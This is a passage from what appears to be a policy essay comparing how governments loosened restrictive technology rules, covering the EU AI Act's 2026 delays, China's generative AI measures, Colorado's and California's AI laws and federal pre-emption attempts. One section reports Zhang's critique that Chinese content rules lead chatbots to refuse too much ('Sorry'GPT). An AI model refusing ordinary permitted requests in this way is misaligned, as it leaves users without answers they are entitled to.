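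For those companies, the recovery was at best partial. Loral filed for bankruptcy in 2003, though only four commercial satellites were sold worldwide in 2002, and it had also lost heavily on a satellite telephone venture. Customers who had redesigned their products around European parts had little reason to switch back. But someone who mainly cared whether the United States would remain the leading country in space would say that it recovered completely, because the control weakened existing companies without stopping Americans from founding new ones.

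That is encouraging for people who fear that a single bad restriction can decide a technology race, but it depended on a new kind of business that nobody could have counted on in 1999. If the industry had kept selling only a few dozen large satellites a year, the European gains might have lasted much longer.

### Why the president was faster than Congress

Encryption took half as long to free from export controls as satellites did, even though the damage was harder to see. Satellite makers could point to lost contracts within a year, while the worst technical harm from the encryption limit stayed hidden until long after repeal. But Clinton could change the encryption rules by himself, in steps, and did so in 1996, 1998 and 2000. Each step was small enough to reverse if the security agencies turned out to be right. Satellites had to wait for a majority in Congress, where a vote to loosen the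 rules could look like a vote for China. Germany's criminal ban on inheritable changes to human DNA is similarly hard to undo because loosening it also requires a legislative majority.

Repeal also had stronger supporters for encryption than for satellites. Almost every software company, bank and online shop had an interest in encryption, and programmers and civil liberties groups also pushed for repeal. The satellite industry was small, and Lamb notes that satellite makers' parent companies depended heavily on Pentagon contracts, which gave them a reason not to fight the controls too hard.

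In both disputes, foreign competitors took sales from American companies, and their success then became the best argument for repeal. Once a German bank could buy strong encryption at home, or a Chinese operator could order a satellite from France, the controls were costing American companies money without keeping the product from anyone. CEPA's *H200* makes a similar argument about American controls on AI chips. But the argument gets stronger only as foreign products improve, so it is most persuasive after the competitors that the controls helped create are established.

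Rivalry with Europe over satellite sales gave Congress a reason to loosen the satellite rules, because officials did not think a French satellite threatened the United States. But fear of China, which had produced the law, kept part of it in force after the rest was gone.

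## AI rules in the European Union and China

The European Union (EU) has AI rules that are harder to change than China's. The EU passed one long statute on most uses of AI, and can amend it only with a vote of the European Parliament and the agreement of national governments. Chinese ministries issue short administrative rules, usually on one problem at a time. Similarly, President Clinton could loosen the US encryption rules by himself but needed Congress to loosen the satellite rules. Both the EU and China have softened their AI rules for fear of falling behind, which took the EU eight months and China three.

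### A law about uses meets a model with every use

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act sorts AI systems by use. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and classes others as high-risk, including programs that rank job applicants, mark exams or assess borrowers. The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data, keep technical records and make sure a person can oversee it. Chatbot makers have a lighter duty to make sure people are told they are talking to a machine, and the Act adds no duties for most other software.

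A general-purpose model fits badly into this scheme, because the same model can write a poem or rank job applicants. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nineteen months after the proposal, and in June 2023 Parliament voted to add duties for developers of such models. That November, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models, partly to protect young companies such as Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Negotiators reached a compromise in December that requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must also test for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents.

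The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, more than three years after it was proposed. The delay had one benefit, because if the EU had passed the original text in 2022, the law would have largely failed to cover the systems people were arguing about a year later.

The EU's AI Act applies in stages. Its bans applied from February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. Most high-risk duties were due on 2 August 2026, with an extra year for AI built into products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices.

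### Why the EU wanted more time

Five weeks after the Act entered into force, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness that the Commission had requested. He warned that Europe was falling behind the United States, mostly in technology. American developers had built about 70% of the leading general-purpose models since 2017, and 40 of the 147 European start-ups to reach a value of $1 billion had moved their headquarters abroad. Draghi blamed overlapping digital rules, along with scarce venture capital, a divided market and expensive energy.

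Draghi's figures cover years before the AI Act was in force, so they can't show that it did any damage. But they made European leaders much more nervous about adding to the regulatory burden. In September 2025, Draghi called for a pause in the Act's provisions on high-risk systems until people understood the rules' drawbacks better.

In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay to EU AI rules, and a Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause. The American government was also applying pressure. Vice President Vance had told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and President Trump later threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

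The EU was also late in preparing to apply the Act. The Act states many high-risk duties in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and leaves it to technical standards to specify what a company should measure. The law presumes that a company complies if it follows the official standards. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish them by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Several governments had also not set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. Companies therefore faced fines of up to 3% of their worldwide turnover before the standards for judging their compliance were finished. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, gives these delays as the reason for new dates and acknowledges that the burden had been "heavier than expected".

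On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed that the high-risk duties start once the standards were ready, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028. Parliament and the national governments made those deadlines the fixed start dates. Companies can now plan for known dates, but the duties will not start early if the standards are ready in 2026. If the standards are late again, legislators will have to choose between a second delay and the same legal confusion.

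### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied. The law firm Cooley lists the main delays:

| Duty | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, education, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
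| At least one supervised testing scheme (a "sandbox") in each country | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The Omnibus also narrowed several duties permanently. An AI component that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people or property. Most of the high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery law by August 2028. Employers no longer have to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough, but they must take measures to support that understanding. Small and medium-sized firms may now use a simplified quality management system, which the Act had offered only to the very smallest firms.

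Legislators refused some of the Commission's other requests. The Commission had wanted to stop requiring registration for systems that their makers judge exempt from the high-risk rules. Parliament and the governments kept the registration requirement but shortened the form. Steptoe, another law firm, points out that the Omnibus left in place the bans and the duties for general-purpose models, both of which already applied. The Commission's powers to enforce the model rules began in August 2026 as planned.

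The EU gave employers, banks and schools that use AI sixteen months of relief, but gave the developers of the best models almost none. That choice makes more sense as an attempt to speed up the use of AI than as an attempt to help Europe in a race to build the best models. Scott Alexander also thought that rules could do real damage to the use of AI.

Two new bans take effect in the EU on 2 December 2026. They prohibit selling AI systems meant to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. The bans also cover general image generators if such output is foreseeable and repeatable and the provider has no adequate safeguards. Ordinary users break the law only if they set out to make the images.

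### Systems that escape for good

The delay will still have an effect after 2027 because the Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start, until their makers significantly change the design. The European Union explains in the amended rules that one sale is enough to qualify for this exemption. A company that lawfully sells a single copy of a hiring program in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same version to private employers after the deadline.

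The delay also gives companies sixteen more months to release products that may never have to comply. How much this matters depends on how often companies redesign those products. Most AI products change quickly, and a company that leaves its program unchanged to avoid the law will soon have an outdated one, but a bank that likes its old credit-scoring system might keep it for years.

### What companies had already spent

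Companies do not have to publish what they spend on compliance, so the total is unknown. In 2021 the Commission's impact assessment estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs equal 5.3% to 8.5% of the system's value. A firm without a quality management system would also pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it, according to a study for the Commission.

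By those estimates, a firm that was ready in August 2026 would pay about €95,000 to maintain its system for sixteen months before the law required one. Some of that money would still be useful, since the firm will need most of the paperwork in December 2027 and may make fewer mistakes in the meantime. But a competitor that ignored the deadline would save the whole amount. When the next deadline approaches, more companies may wait to see whether it is postponed.

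### Corrected in time, or abandoned untried

Defenders of the Omnibus say the EU corrected a mistake before it did much harm. The EU had set a date for the high-risk duties, found that nobody could meet it properly, and moved it. In their view there is little to recover, because the duties never applied. Europe was short of large technology companies before the Act, so it had no lead for an amendment to restore.

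According to an analysis on Mondaq in early 2026, civil society groups said that the EU was weakening a global benchmark to please large technology companies and an American government hostile to regulation. The analysis finds some truth on both sides, since the EU could not carry out its own law on time and delay was also the easiest course politically. It adds that in February 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for harm caused by AI.

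That withdrawal makes the delay worse for people whom a high-risk system treats unfairly. If a program wrongly rejects a job applicant in 2027, she can still sue under discrimination and data protection law, but the maker may not have kept the records that the AI Act would have required. The liability proposal would have let courts order companies to hand over such evidence. The duties that begin in December 2027 will not help her if she loses her case for lack of proof.

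The defenders have the better argument on timing. Companies can't follow standards that don't exist, and if the duties had been enforced anyway, regulators would have learned more about the missing standards than about the duties. But late standards don't explain why the EU permanently weakened the duty to train staff or moved machinery to another law. Legislators based those changes on complaints about cost and overlap, which may be fair, though nobody had yet seen the machinery rules in operation. Until at least 2028, nobody will have the evidence to prove that the high-risk duties were themselves a mistake.

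### China's draft and its replacement

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT. The final version came in July and took effect on 15 August. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) calls the turnaround "unusually quick", even for China.

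The revision was more than a change of wording. Translations of the two texts, DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) and AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), differ on almost every duty that companies had found difficult:

| Subject | April draft | July final version |
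|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use, as well as public services | Public services only; research and internal use are exempt |
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Providers take effective measures to make it more accurate |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers take effective measures to improve these qualities |
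| Security assessment | Before any service to the public | Only for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Illegal output | Prevent a repetition within three months, for instance by retraining | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report it; no time limit |
| Users' real identities | Providers must collect them | No such clause |
| Profiling of users | Forbidden | No such ban |
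| Dependence on the service | Prevent it in all users | Prevent it in minors |
| Fines under the rules themselves | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None, but fines under other laws remain |
| Political content | Must reflect "Socialist Core Values" | Must uphold them, and users must too |

The draft required results that no developer could deliver. A language model produces likely text, and no known training method makes all of it true. Nor could a developer read every one of the billions of documents in a training set to check its objectivity. The final version instead requires effort, and a regulator can judge a company's evidence of it.

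In *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, Sun and Zeng trace many of the changes to comments from legal experts and from companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime. The consultation closed on 10 May, and the Cyberspace Administration approved a new version internally thirteen days later. Six other agencies, including the ministries responsible for science and for industry, then signed the rules, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). Sun and Zeng note that the job of promoting AI went largely to these agencies, and that the final version added three articles encouraging innovation.

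The political controls survived because no company could safely ask the government to drop them. The consultation was therefore a good way to find mistakes that burdened developers, but it didn't help people who thought the censorship itself was a mistake.

### How a chatbot gets permission

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public usually has to assess its own service and file the results with the authorities. Although the filing is formally a notification, in practice the company waits for approval, first from the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration and then from Beijing.

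A technical standard published in early 2024 describes the tests. The company writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subversion to breach of copyright. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list of forbidden ones, but no more than 5% on a list that it ought to answer. The second limit prevents a chatbot from passing by refusing everything. Companies must also sample each source of training data and leave out any in which more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful.

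Sun and Zeng report that eleven companies had completed filings by 4 September 2023, three weeks after the rules took effect. The Cyberspace Administration later counted 302 services filed by the end of 2024, 238 of them new that year, or about 20 a month. By the end of March 2025 the number was 346. These figures include only completed filings, not applicants still waiting or companies that never applied.

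The wait for approval set companies back at first. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until 31 August. *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan 2026) reports that other companies waited several months for an answer, and that some gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses.

### Whether the rules cost China the race

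Matt Sheehan studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research organisation in Washington. He wrote the essay after President Trump, in May 2026, cancelled the signing of an order on testing new AI models. Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. Two weeks later he signed a weaker, voluntary version, which asks developers to submit powerful models for government testing thirty days before release instead of ninety.

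Sheehan replies that China has had the world's heaviest AI regulations for four years and largely caught up in that time. When the rules on generative AI took effect, the best Chinese models were far behind, and the gap looked likely to grow. By early 2025, DeepSeek had a model good enough to make American technology shares lose hundreds of billions of dollars in value. Mint reports that Chinese institutions produced 35 notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States, and that China led in AI publications, citations and patents.

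Sheehan thinks that money, researchers and computing power matter much more than policy, and that China did well because it had plenty of researchers and several large technology companies. He also says that American companies have regained some of their lead since 2025 thanks to their advantage in capital and chips. He does not claim that regulation caused China's success, only that a country can impose real duties on AI developers and still compete.

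His case is enough to refute the claim that a country with binding rules must lose the race. It is much weaker evidence of how much the rules slowed Chinese companies, because nobody knows how those companies would have done without them. They might have caught up sooner. Chinese developers also learned a great deal from American models, so part of their progress came from work done under looser rules.

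The Chinese rules were less burdensome than their length suggests, for two reasons. They exempt research, so a laboratory can keep training its next model while a finished one waits for approval. If a six-month wait slows research by 5%, the developer loses 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 months of progress. A rule that stopped training for the same period would set it back six months, twenty times as much. The company also loses revenue and user feedback while it waits, but less than it would in an open market.

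Chinese companies faced little competition from American chatbots at home. OpenAI does not accept registrations from China. Sun and Zeng found people selling ChatGPT accounts on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, but the final rules let the authorities block foreign services that break the rules. Baidu's customers therefore had few alternatives in the summer of 2023. A French company waiting for permission to sell a chatbot in France would have no such protection unless the rule delayed its American competitors too. The EU tries to ensure that foreign competitors face the same delay by applying the AI Act to anyone who sells in Europe.

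### The price of control

Content controls have drawbacks that a comparison of test scores doesn't capture. Zhang (2025) argues in *Nirvana AI Governance* that the list of forbidden content in the Chinese rules sets a zero-risk standard that no provider can meet. Providers protect themselves by making their chatbots refuse too much, a result Zhang calls "'Sorry'GPT", and users lose answers they wanted.

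Regulators set the pass mark at 90%, so they accept some failures, and the standard is less absolute in practice than in the text. The limit on refusals also addresses part of Zhang's complaint, but it does not help people who want to ask about forbidden topics. A chatbot that writes code well is still less useful to a historian in Beijing if it will not discuss the killings of 1989.

Mint reports that compliance costs tend to favour rich companies such as Alibaba and Tencent over smaller ones. Some firms moved away from generative AI in 2023, which could have been an early sign of this. DeepSeek's success suggests that newcomers could still compete, although it had a wealthy hedge fund behind it. Mint also reports that clear limits may save investors from backing a product that Beijing later forbids.

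### Why China's revision was faster

The EU's amendment took 250 days from proposal to entry into force, and the Chinese rules took 126 days from first draft to taking effect. This comparison makes China look faster because its regulators were revising a draft, while the EU was amending a statute. The EU spent 39 months on its own draft.

Most of the difference comes from how many people had to agree. In China, seven agencies under the same government settled the text. In the EU, only the Commission can propose such an amendment. Parliament must then approve it, as must at least 15 of the 27 national governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. No single country has a veto, but each stage takes time. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026. The governments' ambassadors approved it on 13 May, according to Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI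 Omnibus package* (2026), and two parliamentary committees approved it on 2 June. The full Parliament voted next, followed by the governments' ministers on 29 June.

The share of votes in favour in the European Parliament also fell, from 89% on its negotiating position to 65% in the final vote, almost entirely because more members abstained. Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* press release reports 569 votes for the negotiating position, 45 against and 23 abstentions. Its *AI Act* announcement reports 423 votes for the final text, 57 against and 174 abstentions.

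Without the August deadline, the amendment would probably have taken even longer. If the legislators had failed to agree in time, the duties would have applied automatically, which nearly everyone wanted to avoid. EU laws enter into force twenty days after publication unless they name another date. The Omnibus was published on 24 July, so it would have entered into force on 13 August, eleven days too late, but legislators shortened the wait to three days.

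The high-risk duties were also easier to delay because they had not yet taken effect. No job applicant had used them to challenge a decision, and no inspector had built a career on enforcing them, so the delay took away nothing that anyone already had. The main exception is the duty to train staff, which had applied for almost eighteen months before the Omnibus weakened it, though few people outside companies had noticed it.

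China has a shorter record of loosening rules after they take effect. The generative AI measures still have "interim" in their title, but for three years the government has mostly added to them. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content, and in October 2026 the government published draft controls on exporting AI technology. Sheehan describes the method as "small, fast, flexible", with regulators reusing and refining tools from earlier rules. He thinks enforcement has become more reasonable because officials have learned from years of meetings with companies. But companies that rely on officials being reasonable have less protection if those officials change their minds. The ministries that softened a draft in three months could tighten the rules just as quickly.

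Competition with the United States made both governments more willing to listen to companies that complained about strict rules, but gave them no comparable reason to listen to rejected job applicants or censored users. In the same eight months, the EU banned programs that make sexual deepfakes, which shows that legislators can still correct rules that are too lax during a race. But this was an easy case, because the ban did not threaten Europe's position in AI.

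## American state AI laws and federal attempts to override them

The United States has no general AI statute like the EU's, so most of its binding AI rules come from the states. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that a state could serve as a "laboratory" and try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. Since 2025 the White House and its allies in Congress have tried to stop states from regulating AI, partly because they think many different sets of rules would help China. If they succeed, Americans will have fewer ways to find out which rules work.

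### Colorado replaces a law that never applied

Colorado passed the country's first broad state law on AI in May 2024, by 28 votes to 7 in the Senate and 41 to 22 in the House, according to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Like the EU's AI Act, it focused on high-risk uses, such as decisions about jobs, loans, housing and schooling. It required developers and "deployers" (the employers, banks and others that use the systems) to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

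Governor Jared Polis signed the act but urged legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. They tried and failed in the spring of 2025, then tried again that August in a special session called mainly to close a budget gap. KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers abandon special session effort to tweak AI law* (2025) describes how consumer groups, some technology companies and others reached a tentative deal that collapsed overnight, mainly over how liable developers and deployers should be for discrimination. Legislators instead postponed the act until 30 June 2026.

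A working group drafted a replacement for Colorado's 2024 AI act in March 2026. Governor Polis signed it on 14 May, 47 days before the old act was due to start. Robert Rodriguez, the sponsor of both laws, called the first one "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). The new duties begin on 1 January 2027 under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*.

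| Subject | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Duty of reasonable care to prevent it | No new duty; older discrimination laws apply |
| Checks by deployers | Risk management programme and yearly impact assessment | None |
| Reports to the attorney general | Within 90 days of finding discrimination | None |
| Defence for companies that follow a recognised safety framework and fix their own violations | Yes | No |
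| Notice that a program is involved | Yes | Yes, though a prominent public notice is enough |
| After an unfavourable decision | Reasons, correction of data, appeal to a person | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, human review where "commercially reasonable" |

The replacement is stricter in a few places. It covers simpler scoring and ranking software that the 2024 act did not, as Mondaq noted when the draft appeared. It also voids contract terms that would make one company pay for another's discriminatory use of a program.

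The impact assessments that Colorado stopped requiring were the part of its law most likely to show whether a program discriminates. Suppose a program rejects 500 of 1,000 men who apply for jobs and 600 of 1,000 equally qualified women. Under the new law, each rejected woman can learn that a program influenced the decision, correct false information about herself and ask for a person to review the decision. But she can't tell from her own rejection letter whether she is one of the extra 100. A good impact assessment would have compared all 2,000 applicants.

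Enforcement will also be modest at first. The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time.

Colorado took just under two years to repeal its 2024 act. If the act was a mistake of restriction, it did little damage because it never applied, though some companies had paid for assessments that the law no longer requires. Not everyone thought the act needed loosening. Representative Brianna Titone took her name off the 2025 bill in protest when it became only a delay, although she later co-sponsored the replacement. Both sides were arguing from forecasts, because no deployer had carried out an assessment under the act. Nobody knew what one would cost or how much discrimination it would reveal.

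### How much China had to do with it

Colorado's legislators worried mostly about domestic problems. Mondaq lists the cost to small businesses and school districts, the risk that companies would leave the state, and the lack of a matching federal law. Legislators who fear losing employers to Texas are also under competitive pressure, but from another state rather than another country.

On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the 2024 act, and on 24 April the Justice Department asked to join the case. The department's press release quoted an official as saying that "America's success in the AI race will depend on removing barriers to innovation" (Justice Department, 2026). The department's legal argument, which did not involve China, was that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintentional disparities between races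 and sexes but exempted programs designed to increase diversity.

The lawsuit has delayed enforcement of the rewritten law, but it did not start the rewrite, because the working group had published its draft before either of them went to court. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) describes an order that the court made at the parties' request on 27 April. xAI has 28 days after the attorney general adopts his final rules to ask for an injunction. The attorney general can't act on any violation of the old law or its replacement that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. If he adopts the rules on 1 January 2027, the last day the statute allows, xAI can wait until 29 January to file, and the judge may then take months. The state can't act against an employer that ignores the law in the meantime, though a rejected applicant can still sue under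 older discrimination laws.

Businesses also wanted more time. In October the attorney general promised to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) replied in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that such a promise is not binding, and asked that the duties start at least twelve months after the final rules. European companies made much the same complaint about their missing technical standards. If Colorado granted the request, the duties would begin around the end of 2027, more than three and a half years after Polis signed the first act.

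### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have regulated the developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time. The bill covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to submit safety plans and be able to turn off models under their control, and the attorney general could have held them liable for harm.

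Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (California Governor's Office, 2024), he argued that regulating only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of researchers for advice. According to Loring's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025), their June 2025 report recommended openness about safety practices, reporting of harmful incidents and thresholds that the state can adjust. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

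| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | Write it, follow it and publish an edited copy | Write it, follow it and publish it |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | Not required |
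| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, more for repeat violations | Up to $1 million per violation |

The objection in the veto message also applies to SB 53, which still singles out models by the computing power used to train them and has a revenue test that narrows it further to a handful of companies. The main change was that SB 53 required less of those companies than SB 1047 would have. Most of them had already published safety plans voluntarily, so the law mainly stopped them from quietly dropping the practice. Anthropic, which had been lukewarm about SB 1047, endorsed SB 53.

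SB 1047 never took effect, so California could not learn from how it worked in practice. The legislature did learn what developers and the governor would accept, and experts told it to collect evidence before doing more. Collecting evidence first is defensible, and close to Collingridge's advice to make errors easy to find. But people who thought the veto allowed developers too much freedom, including the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, later got only part of what they wanted. Public safety plans and incident reports became compulsory fifteen months after the veto, but the shutdown requirement did not return.

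In July 2026 Illinois passed a law with duties similar to California's, plus yearly independent audits from 2028, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course*. SB 1047 would have required such audits two years earlier, but the California governor's veto of that bill did not prevent another state from adopting the idea. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and requires large developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, as SB 1047 would have done.

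### Biden's order and the ease of cancelling it

The federal government had once set rules for the same developers. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make them report on the training and safety testing of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The order also directed dozens of agencies to write guidance on AI. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, a few hours after taking office and 448 days after Biden signed it. A proposed rule requiring quarterly reports was still unfinished.

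This reversal was much quicker than any in the earlier cases. Trump could revoke the order with one signature, whether it was a mistaken restriction, as his supporters said, or a good rule, and companies could then stop reporting at once. He did not have to show that the reports had slowed anyone down, and nobody had had time to find out whether they were useful.

Some effects of Biden's executive order on AI outlasted it. The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up to test models, continued under a new name. The White House also rewrote Biden's guidance on how agencies use AI, but kept the requirement to take extra care with systems that affect people's rights or safety. The new administration kept these parts because it had its own uses for them.

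Easy reversal weakens good rules even before anyone revokes them, because a company that expects a rule to disappear after the next election has little reason to hire people to comply with it. The NIH's guidelines on recombinant DNA were also easy to change after 1979, but only through a public procedure, so nobody could abolish them quickly without explaining why. Biden's executive order had no such protection, and he had used an order because Congress would not pass a law.

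### Three attempts to overrule the states

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state law with a federal *floor*, which sets a minimum and lets states add stricter rules, or a federal *ceiling*, which stops them from going further. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. It included a clause more drastic than either, which would have barred states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years without putting any federal rules in their place.

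In the Senate, supporters tied the ban to federal money for broadband. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican whose state protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version and then withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. The margin overstates the opposition, since the clause's main sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it once he had lost. But many Republicans did object, including seventeen governors who did not want the federal government to cancel their states' laws.

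Republican leaders tried to put a similar ban in the annual defence bill that autumn and failed again. On 11 December 2025 Trump issued an executive order instead. A president cannot cancel a state law alone, so the order used indirect methods. It created a Justice Department team to sue states, threatened to withhold some broadband money, and directed the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026. Trump criticised Colorado's act by name in the order. The Commerce Department had still not released its list when the Justice Department joined the case against that act in April, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

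### The case for one national rule

Some people who have tried to regulate AI themselves support pre-emption. When Governor Polis signed Colorado's first AI act, he asked Congress to replace such laws with a single national one, and he later backed a federal moratorium. The Reason Foundation's *Governor Polis signed Colorado's restrictive AI law but supports a federal moratorium* cites an estimate that a similar California law would cost each company about $20,000 in the first year, and suggests that the cost would grow if more states passed such laws.

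The total depends on how much work a company can reuse. If it faces n such laws and can reuse a fraction f of its paperwork each time, it pays

$20,000 × [1 + (n − 1)(1 − f)]

Complying with ten laws would cost $200,000 if none of the work could be reused, and $65,000 if three-quarters of it could. Either sum could matter to a small lender or recruitment agency, but a company that spends billions on training would hardly notice. So the complaint about conflicting rules is much stronger against laws like Colorado's than against SB 53, which exempts small firms from most of its duties.

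The argument that state AI laws could make the United States lose its lead over China in frontier models applies only to laws that slow the companies building those models. Colorado's law instead regulates how employers and banks use software. Slower adoption might still hurt the economy, as the Justice Department's reference to "barriers" suggests. California and New York do regulate frontier developers, but the requirements to publish a plan and report incidents take little time away from research. A state could pass a law that slowed training by months, as SB 1047's opponents thought that bill might have done, but no state had such a law in force in 2026.

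A better argument for national rules is that California's laws affect people in other states. A developer that writes a safety plan to comply with California law will use it everywhere, because it does not train a separate model for each state. Californian legislators therefore make decisions for people who can't vote them out. The risks also cross state lines, since a model that helps someone attack a power grid is equally dangerous wherever its developer is based. These points support federal safety rules, but not a ten-year ban on state rules with nothing to replace them.

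### What a state can find out

Suppose a new rule is equally likely to bring the country a net gain or a net loss of 100 a year, and two years of use will show which. If a bad rule does no further harm once repealed, the expected value over those two years is 0 for both a nationwide trial and a trial in Colorado, which has about 2% of the population. If a bad rule also leaves lasting damage, equal to 50 nationwide and proportionally less in Colorado, the expected value falls to −25 for the nationwide trial and −0.5 for the Colorado trial.

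If people are 80% sure that the rule is good, the nationwide trial becomes the better choice. Even with the lasting damage, it is worth 0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 250 = 110, compared with 2.2 for Colorado's. State experiments are most useful for rules that people seriously doubt and whose mistakes would outlast repeal. When almost everyone expects a rule to work, waiting for a small state to test it deprives the rest of the country of its benefits.

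The calculation assumes that the rule affects only the state that adopts it. This is roughly true of Colorado's law but not of California's SB 53. If every large developer follows SB 53 nationwide, there will be no similar American developers outside the law to compare them with. California can still check whether companies comply and read the incident reports, but it will struggle to show that the law prevented anything.

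A ban on state AI laws is also a large experiment. If leaving AI to its developers is a mistake, the ten-year moratorium would have imposed that mistake on all fifty states at once, and Americans would have had to look abroad for evidence of a better approach. Only another act of Congress could have ended the moratorium early, and Congress can be slow to act. Satellite makers first complained to it in 1999 and got relief in 2014. Colorado, by comparison, repealed its AI act in two years, despite a failed session, angry lobbyists and a collapsed deal.

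### After the November election

In the November 2026 election, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They also won six more governorships, for a total of 30. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice.

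The result makes another moratorium very unlikely, because its supporters now need Democratic votes in both houses. The National Law Review expects Democrats to treat federal rules as a minimum that states can exceed. For example, Lau and colleagues report that in November the Democrat Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, her bill on advanced models with the Republican Jay Obernolte, so that it would override only state laws weaker than its own rules. Obernolte had not agreed to the change.

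Passing such a bill will be much harder than blocking a ban. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats need four Republican votes. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both houses, which means eleven Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Democrats also disagree among themselves about licensing and liability. A serious accident or Republican fear of losing again could win more votes for a bill, but otherwise the states will probably continue to write most of the binding rules.

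In the 2026 cases, rivalry with China has slowed American experiments more than it has stopped them. Three states have laws on frontier models, and Colorado has enacted its second attempt at an AI law, although its attorney general cannot enforce it until a judge rules. Trump can continue to sue states until his term ends in January 2029. His successor could cancel the executive order behind those lawsuits on the first day, as Trump did with Biden's.

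## American export controls on AI chips

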